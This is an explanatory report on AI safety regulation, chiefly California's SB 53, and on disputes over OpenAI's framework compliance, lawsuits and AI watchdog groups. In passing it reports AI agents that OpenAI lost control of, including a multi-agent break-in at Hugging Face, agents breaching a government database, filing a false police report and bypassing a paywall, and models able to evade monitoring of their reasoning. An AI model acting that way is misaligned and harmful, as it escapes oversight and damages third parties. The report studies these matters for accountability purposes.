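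A large frontier developer that breaks the law can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). Smaller developers of frontier models have some of the same duties, such as reporting incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, kept risk assessments of in-house models out of public view, and excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

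Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties, and the National Law Review notes that private parties have no right to sue for a breach of SB 53. They may still be able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Courts have let private plaintiffs use it to enforce other laws they could not sue under directly, unless the legislature has ruled that out. Plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice, and they can win a court order or get their money back but cannot collect penalties.

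### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will similarly require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident and may have to pay up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the act with the laws of California and Illinois because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Of the three, only Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit.

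The EU has a binding AI Act and a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to help show they comply with the Act. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* contrasts the EU's requirement that companies manage risk with California's requirement that they publish a plan for managing it. Under the EU code, regulators see a company's full safety framework, while the public may get only a summary.

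The AI Act also allows much larger fines. For general-purpose models, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated its hacking ability "high" under the company's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

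In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked such autonomy.

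The published documents settle that OpenAI rated the model "high" and explained the condition about autonomy in the safety report. According to Gallagher, OpenAI also acknowledged in that report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Two things remained in dispute:

- **The meaning of the framework.** Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. Neither did Mowshowitz or Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher.
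- **The model's abilities.** OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgement, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

Ambiguity would help OpenAI more against a charge of making a false statement than against a charge of failing to follow its framework. SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. It has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, though a court might impose a smaller penalty for an honest mistake.

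Johnston of the Midas Project called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because a company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under SB 53 and the EU code. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. For three of them, OpenAI set out a scale from tier 1 to tier 3.

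OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. None of their system cards gave a tier in any category. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project had concluded that OpenAI broke the law at least three times.

According to Forlini, the framework commits OpenAI to assigning every new model a tier in each category and applying different safeguards for each tier. The framework's wording is looser. OpenAI wrote that it would estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers", and its tier tables contain descriptions and examples but no safeguards. Each step of the Midas Project's argument therefore needs checking against the text.

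The new framework is the document that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. OpenAI wrote in its introduction that, for the purposes of SB 53, "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" (FGF is its abbreviation for the new document). When Forlini asked about the missing tiers, OpenAI replied that it was "confident" of its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. That may be true of its internal work, but it does not make the older document the one OpenAI must follow under SB 53. OpenAI has a better argument elsewhere in the introduction, where it describes the two frameworks as "together" setting out its practices. On that reading, an assessment under the Preparedness Framework could also carry out the new one.

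The phrase "where appropriate and practicable" gives OpenAI some discretion over whether to assign tiers, but OpenAI committed itself more firmly elsewhere. It wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. A company could perhaps review the tiers without choosing one, but it would then be hard to explain the purpose of the review.

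OpenAI's framework contains no explicit promise to publish a tier. OpenAI wrote that it records its results in a model report, which it equates with the transparency report required by SB 53, and publishes details in system cards "or in other reporting". OpenAI could therefore have published the tiers elsewhere, so their absence from the system cards does not quite prove a violation. But the law requires a company to publish its transparency report "clearly and conspicuously", and a tier that a watchdog could not find would hardly meet that requirement.

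SB 53 partly fills the gap in the framework by requiring the transparency report to summarise the results of the assessments the framework calls for. If OpenAI assigned tiers but kept them private, it may have left out a required result. If it assigned none, it may have failed to follow its framework. It could defend itself against both claims by showing that tiers were not appropriate or practicable for these models, or that the results it published were an adequate summary. The attorney general could find out which happened by requesting OpenAI's internal assessments.

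The strength of the allegation also varies by category.

| Risk | Tiers in the framework | What OpenAI published about the models | Strength of the allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three, for use in decisions | Assessments under the Preparedness Framework, including a "critical" rating for Astra | Moderate: the rating gives much of the same information |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three, mainly about biology and chemistry | Assessments under the Preparedness Framework | Moderate, for the same reason |
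| Harmful manipulation | None; the approach is "exploratory" | No tier | Weak: OpenAI had no scale to apply |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Findings on alignment and monitoring, but no tier | Strongest |

Tier 3 for cyberattacks is described in almost the same way as the Preparedness Framework's "critical" level, so a reader could match one to the other. Harmful manipulation is not among SB 53's catastrophic risks, and OpenAI probably included it because of the EU code.

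Loss of control is different because, as the Midas Project pointed out, the Preparedness Framework has no such category. The framework covers models that improve AI systems, which is one part of the problem, but it provides no overall loss-of-control rating. The missing rating mattered for Astra because OpenAI reported that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their written reasoning when told to try in tests, and the description of tier 2 includes that ability.

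Even a clear violation might cost OpenAI little. The penalty clause does not specify how to count violations. If a court treated each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. If it counted every missing tier in the three categories that have tiers, nine violations would bring the maximum to $9 million. OpenAI's statement that it is confident of compliance could also fall under the ban on misleading statements, but the good-faith exception would protect OpenAI if it reasonably believed what it said.

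### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. In his office's press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls.

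The cover of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's office cites the Unfair Competition Law and California's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state can base an unfair competition claim on a breach of another law, so a violation of SB 53 could support such a claim.

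Much of the story was already public. Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. OpenAI had acknowledged the break-in in a report on 26 August. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face had disclosed that the intruders accessed five customer datasets. Readers can compare these accounts with OpenAI's earlier assurances about its safeguards, which are also public.

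Xinhua reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office during the state's investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, while the complaint counts only 27 incidents that OpenAI had disclosed publicly. Someone reading only public documents could not have learned the higher figure. The two counts are comparable only if they use the same definition of an incident, and the totals alone do not show whether they do.

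The complaint also shows that a subpoena can produce little at first. Bonta served one on OpenAI on 30 September. By his account, the company responded with some publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is right, the state relied largely on the same kind of material as the watchdogs when it sued. During the lawsuit, it can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over more.

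To show that OpenAI misled people, the state needs specific assurances that it can compare with events. The complaint says OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. But OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. That is good evidence that OpenAI did not keep a promise of constant oversight, if it made one in those terms. The nuisance claim depends more on legal interpretation, because a court would have to decide whether risky experiments inside a company interfere with public rights.

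OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the break-in (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of related profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would together owe $400,000 in penalties. If it instead counted a violation for every customer who received a misleading assurance, they could owe far more. The case had not gone to trial by early December, and the state's allegations remained unproven.

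### Four nonprofits against five developers

Also in November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had acquired xAI. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. One of their lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, whose staff had helped Not For Private Gain assess OpenAI's promises to California. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks court orders under the same law as Bonta's main claim.

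Without a subpoena, the nonprofits built their opening argument from public sources. They cite news reports about agents that entered an Australian government database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. They also quote the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. In an amended S-1 filed on 10 November, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

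These sources are good evidence that the companies knew about the risks, though their weight varies. One quotation comes from a blog post Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, while false statements in the S-1 carry legal liability. None of the sources shows by itself that developing the technology is an unlawful or unfair business practice. The plaintiffs argue that the companies cannot reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. The court would have to decide whether it can stop that conduct under the Unfair Competition Law. This case had not reached trial by early December either.

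If the nonprofits win, executives may become less willing to talk about catastrophe in interviews. They would find it harder to remove the same warnings from a securities filing, because liability for the filing also covers omissions.

### Do companies promise less once the law binds them?

Readers can test whether SB 53 led companies to write weaker promises by comparing the companies' frameworks from before and after the law took effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve policies that can serve as a baseline, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

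Anthropic had supported SB 53. Just before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher found the new document much less detailed, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment from that policy in February 2026.

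OpenAI separated its documents in a similar way. In February it was defending itself over a requirement in the Preparedness Framework, and in May it named the new, looser framework as the one that SB 53 required. In the new framework, OpenAI wrote that it would keep using the Preparedness Framework, including where its practices "go beyond current legal requirements". The timing is consistent with the February dispute having made OpenAI more careful about what it bound itself to do. But OpenAI also needed a public document for the EU code, so the dispute may have had little to do with it.

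Both companies legally bound themselves to less than they had promised voluntarily. That supports the worry about the law but does not show that the law made them promise less overall. Anthropic's pause commitment was in its voluntary policy, which it had already separated from its SB 53 framework, so fear of SB 53 penalties is a poor explanation for dropping the commitment. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024, more than a year before California passed the law, that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

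The earlier frameworks were not especially firm either. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company that did set a precise limit could ignore it without a legal penalty under SB 53. In August 2025 xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

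SB 53 partly covers the voluntary policies because it bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. Anthropic can drop a voluntary safeguard without violating its compliance framework, but it could break the law by claiming to still use that safeguard.

The new laws also made OpenAI's published plans broader. Its new framework covers loss of control, a category the Midas Project could not find in the older one, and commits OpenAI to a yearly review and a public log of material changes with the reasons for them. But OpenAI's commitments on some subjects are less precise in this binding framework.

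Two companies are too few to show how much of this the law caused. A better test would check, across all twelve policies on METR's list, whether companies too small for SB 53's main duties kept firmer wording than companies subject to those duties. If the small companies' policies had become just as vague, competition or imitation would be a more likely explanation than the law.

Lawmakers could reduce companies' incentive to write weak rules by setting some of the rules themselves. Gallagher points out that public companies do not write the accounting standards their auditors apply. However, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, has argued that SB 53's flexibility is a strength because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to choose the best standards.

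OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but it asked California to strengthen the law after the Hugging Face break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the rules to go beyond reporting (Fortune, 2026). A company has less to lose from a strict rule when its competitors must follow it too.

California may not need a new law to get more precise promises. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices the state still has to make. If California had required a published tier for every model and every catastrophic risk, the Midas Project and OpenAI would have had little to argue about in September.

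## Who does the checking, and does it change what companies do?

In 2026, The Midas Project twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Two years earlier, its founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only full-time employee, and it had started work with less than $25,000. Several other groups that check AI companies are about as small.

### Small groups and their donors

The figures below for The Midas Project come from Johnston's 2024 appeal on its fundraising page and from the policy on its current donation page. Those for the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tougher antitrust law, come from its website. Those for Encode come from Goldman (2025), *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, and from a news article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

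| Group | People | Money | Declared interests and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch, at its launch in 2024 | Zach Stein-Perlman | None | No affiliation with any organisation |
| The Midas Project, late 2024 | One full-time employee | Mainly individual donors; the largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | No direct corporate money from companies in the industries it monitors, and none from their leaders (2026 policy) |
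| The Tech Oversight Project, 2025 | Three people profiled on its website | Philanthropic organisations only, including Omidyar Network and Economic Security Project Action | Past one-off projects with the technology companies DuckDuckGo and Proton |
| Encode, 2025 | Three full-time employees | Some from the Future of Life Institute | No funding from Elon Musk |

A group this small can stop at any time. Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch without setting up a legal entity for it, and at the time asked readers for help finding an institution to take it in. The project's newsletter published twelve posts between May 2024 and June 2025, with a gap of more than five months in the middle. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

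University teams can keep a project going more easily because new researchers can replace those who leave. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, has had several editions. Its researchers can still go to work for the companies they rate, as Kevin Klyman did when he joined Google. Journalists and bloggers who read filings have their own audiences and incomes, but they mostly read a document when it is in the news, and few return a year later to see what happened.

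The donors have interests too. Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it had bought just under 50,000 shares of Anthropic from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*, published by ImpactAlpha, gives the price as $1.5 million. Omidyar owned a small part of OpenAI's main rival while it was funding the Tech Oversight Project, which published *The OpenAI Files* with Midas in June 2025. The two groups stated that they had received no support of any kind from Musk, Anthropic "or any other OpenAI competitor", according to The Verge's article, which TechYes reproduced. Omidyar's funding does not contradict that statement, because Omidyar is an investor in a competitor and not a competitor itself, but a reader weighing the report would still want to know about the shares.

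There is no sign that the Anthropic shares influenced *The OpenAI Files*, and readers can check most of its claims against the sources it lists. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reported in April 2026 that The Guardian had launched an AI series with Omidyar's backing and disclosed the same shares only later.

Midas's policy might not exclude such money either. It rules out direct contributions from AI companies and gifts from their leaders, but does not mention foundations that own AI shares. Midas reserves the right, though, to decline any gift that could compromise its independence or appear to.

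Some groups that want more openness from AI companies do not fully disclose their own funding. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action, which campaigns for transparency at AI companies, for passing at least $5.5 million to political action committees without naming the donors.

### OpenAI's demands for its critics' documents

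Johnston told potential donors in 2024 that some institutions found Midas hard to support because its adversarial work carried legal and reputational risk. The legal risk became real in August 2025, when a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Johnston also received one at his home in Oklahoma. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits in all, according to Futurism.

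OpenAI issued them as part of its lawsuit with Musk. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces the nine requests in Calvin's subpoena, which OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had posted online. Several ask about links to Musk, Meta or the Future of Life Institute. Others go much further and ask for:

- documents showing all of Encode's funding sources, with amounts and dates
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or any change to it
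- all documents and communications about SB 53, which California's legislature was still debating.

Johnston's subpoena left out SB 53 but covered OpenAI's governance and all of Midas's funders. He said complying would in practice have meant giving OpenAI a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee Midas had spoken to about the restructuring.

Kwon defended the subpoenas as routine in litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. Kwon wrote that lawyers normally first ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower request. He added that deputies often deliver legal papers as a part-time job and that this one had phoned Calvin in advance. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary accused the groups of dodging questions about their funding, and wanted to know whether their backers held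 "direct equity stakes in competitors" (The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*).

Calvin believed that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Encode denied any funding from Musk and refused to hand over documents. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later with several of the groups, pointed out that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding. Page also named three recipients, including Midas, that had filed no brief in the case. All three had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring.

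OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask about Musk's money, since it had accused Musk of harassing it and wanted evidence. It also had some reason to ask about Encode in particular, which had received money from the Future of Life Institute, a group Musk advises. Neither reason explains why OpenAI needed everything Encode had written about SB 53. Such requests are often negotiated, as Kwon said, but Calvin says OpenAI never replied to Encode's objections.

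On 29 August a magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI had to wait before inquiring further into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and Meta's possible role in it (Koenig 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Some of OpenAI's requests to Encode covered the same subjects. The ruling was about what OpenAI could investigate and when, so it does not settle whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone.

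OpenAI also read too much into a document, as its critics sometimes do. It suspected that Musk was connected to another group, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, partly because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that their street used to be called Tesla Street.

O'Leary's question about equity stakes was reasonable, and in the Tech Oversight Project's case anyone could have answered it from two public web pages, the group's list of funders and Omidyar's announcement about Anthropic. A company has a harder time justifying a subpoena on these grounds when a group publishes its funders.

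The subpoenas burdened the nonprofits even though Encode turned over nothing. Free legal help saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (2025). Johnston said that insurance brokers refused to cover Midas after the news coverage. Former employees may also be more reluctant to talk to a nonprofit if they think OpenAI could obtain the messages. Midas still later published its two SB 53 complaints.

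### When critics get a document or a statement

A company can respond to criticism by publishing something, changing a rule or behaving differently. Publishing is usually the easiest, and it is what critics have most often gotten companies to do.

Around the launch of AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman sent several companies long lists of questions and got almost no response. After the questions went online, an Anthropic employee replied with corrections and two facts that had not been public. The disclosures were small, but their cause is unusually clear because the employee was answering the questions.

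The outcome of Midas's campaign against Cognition is harder to interpret. Midas wanted the startup to test its coding agent for dangerous capabilities. Cognition released an acceptable use policy, which tells customers what they may not do with the product. Johnston counted this as a response, but not a strong enough one. Cognition would probably have needed such a policy anyway, as a young company selling software to businesses.

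In spring 2026 critics turned their attention to Leading the Future, a network of political groups that opposes much AI regulation. Midas published research on its tactics, and WIRED reported that an affiliate had paid influencers for advertisements without disclosing who funded them. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) publicised both on 4 May and said OpenAI was among the network's funders.

Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) acknowledged "questions" about the network. OpenAI stated that it had never donated to a super PAC, that its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that no outside political group spoke for it. The critics got a correction to the claim that OpenAI had funded the network, and a clear public position they can now compare with OpenAI's later conduct. But OpenAI did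 not say that it or Brockman would do anything differently. With elections coming in November, it had good reason to distance itself from the network even if no watchdogs had asked about it.

### When a company changes a rule

The clearest case began with documents that OpenAI had never made public. On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Altman apologised the next day. Vox published leaked company documents on 22 May, and within about a day OpenAI told former employees that it would not take this equity. It also released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual.

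Altman said OpenAI had already been revising its exit paperwork for about a month, so some change may have been coming anyway. OpenAI also had to worry about its staff, who had equity at stake and could leave for a rival. But revising the paperwork gave OpenAI no obvious reason to release hundreds of former employees that particular week. The reports are by far the best explanation for the timing and probably for how far OpenAI went. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, later called the affair the company's most significant crisis to date and praised Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee who had spoken out about the agreements.

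This success came from a leak and from journalism, and close readers of public documents contributed little to it. A few weeks before the Vox report, Stein-Perlman had asked at least three AI companies to promise that they did not use such agreements. None had done so by the time Stein-Perlman published the questions.

Public documents played a larger part in the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain published an open letter that relied on OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. In May, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, crediting both civic leaders and its talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the restructuring and had been looking into it since before the letter, so they may well have insisted on the change even without the letter. The letter seems to have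 helped people who already had power over OpenAI.

A company may also make a change soon after a complaint for unrelated reasons. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not yet named a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano soon afterwards, but finding a director usually takes more than a few days. The approaching deadline in OpenAI's agreement with California explains the appointment better than the complaint does.

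Companies can also respond by weakening a rule. After Midas accused OpenAI of breaching its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI named a looser document as the one SB 53 required it to follow, though it also needed that document for European regulators.

### When a company behaves differently

Changes in conduct are the hardest to establish because outsiders see so little of it. OpenAI's exit agreements are probably one example, since the company gave up a threat it had been making to departing employees. The silent guardrail in Anthropic's Fable 5 may be another, but some of the complaints came from paying customers, whom Anthropic had a commercial reason to satisfy.

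OpenAI stood by the subpoenas after Calvin described them publicly on 10 October 2025, despite criticism from inside and outside the company. Achiam, whom Goldman quoted, wrote that it "doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his whole career at risk. Kwon published the text of the requests but continued to defend them, and noted that the period for gathering evidence had ended. Mowshowitz contrasted this with the exit agreements, where OpenAI had moved quickly to fix the problem.

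One possible reason for the difference is that the exit agreements affected OpenAI's own employees, whom it needed to keep, while the subpoenas affected outsiders who already opposed it. Two cases are too few to be sure, but the restructuring also fits this pattern, because the attorneys general had power over OpenAI that its other critics did not.

Other evidence suggests that watchdogs have had little effect on the industry as a whole. Average scores on the transparency index fell in 2025 while several groups were demanding more openness. Changes to the index account for part of the drop, and companies might have disclosed even less without the pressure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their pledges to pause development, although watchdogs were following those pledges closely.

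In 2024, Johnston told donors that Midas did not have a strong record of getting AI companies to change how they governed themselves or assessed risks. He thought campaigns might need to reach a critical mass before companies took them seriously. That could be true, but a founder would have reason to hope so even if the group were ineffective. Johnston also said that Midas would consider closing or changing direction if it saw no clear signs of impact.

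People also remember the campaigns that seemed to work better than the ones that didn't. A watchdog could correct for this by keeping a dated list of everything it asked companies to do and what happened after each request. If companies met 5 requests out of 100, they might easily have planned those five changes already. The watchdog could make a rough estimate of how likely that was by checking how often companies made similar changes that nobody had asked for.

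### What AI can read, and what it gets wrong

AI models could help small groups most, because they can read documents that one person has no time for, such as all the exhibits to Anthropic's S-1. A model could also have compared the versions of Anthropic's certificate in minutes and found the 61% clause that Stein-Perlman missed. An ordinary file comparison program would be enough to find the changed words, but a model would be more useful for noticing why 61% mattered on a board of five.

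Longterm Wiki's *AI Now Institute* page shows how an AI reader can go wrong. The site uses AI to check its facts against sources, and one of its entries listed Omidyar Network as a funder of the AI Now Institute in 2021. The site's checker in March 2026 was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It marked the entry as contradicted by the source, with 95% confidence. According to the source, AI Now had accepted no corporate donations since mid-2022. That doesn't contradict a claim about 2021, and Omidyar is a philanthropic investor, so its funding may not count as a corporate donation.

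In April the same model checked the claim again and called it "outdated", also with 95% confidence. That was closer to the truth, but the stated confidence evidently meant little. The model had quoted the source correctly and then drawn a conclusion the quotation did not support, which is harder to catch than an invented quotation. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a person should still compare the passage with the conclusion before publishing an accusation, and should not count two runs of the same model as two independent readers.

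Mowshowitz used GPT-5 to analyse OpenAI's subpoena, choosing OpenAI's own model to be fair to the company. The model helped produce a highly critical reading with many legal terms, such as "associational privilege". Mowshowitz wisely labelled it an amateur analysis, because legal language can make an untested argument sound like a lawyer's opinion.

### Standards for the work

Accusations are easiest to check when they cite the exact clause and version of a document. Not For Private Gain's September assessment, for example, cites section 5.2 of the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI works with outsiders on evaluations, and section 5 of the newer framework, where OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". A reader can quickly find both passages and decide whether the second is weaker. Giving the version's date can also help. OpenAI had promised to review the Preparedness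 Framework at least once a year, and the version in force in September 2026 was 17 months old.

Watchdogs should also ask a company for its explanation before publishing. Stein-Perlman allowed a week for replies and admitted not trying hard to get them. One reader thought answering a question about Anthropic's duties to its investors would require consulting lawyers at length. Two or three weeks would be fairer for legal questions, unless the delay would leave people in danger. If the company does not answer, the watchdog can publish the question and the date it was sent. Companies could do the same for their critics. Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him if it had simply asked.

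Corrections should stay visible beside the original claims. AI Lab Watch published the change in Anthropic's score, and Longterm Wiki shows that its two checks disagreed, so readers can see how reliable each has been.

Watchdogs could copy a funding disclosure rule used by some nonprofit newsrooms. Proof News promises to name every donor who gives $5,000 or more in a year, and MuckRock's *Financial Information* page describes the same threshold. Groups that assess AI companies should also say whether their major funders own shares in any of them. ImpactAlpha made a similar disclosure in its article on the Anthropic purchase, noting that two of the foundations involved had sponsored its work.

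Finally, the files need to outlast the person who collected them. If Stein-Perlman's shared copies of Anthropic's certificate disappeared, Delaware could supply new ones, but it does not keep old versions of safety policies, blog posts or companies' replies to questions. A watchdog can preserve those by depositing dated copies with a library or public web archive when it publishes its findings.
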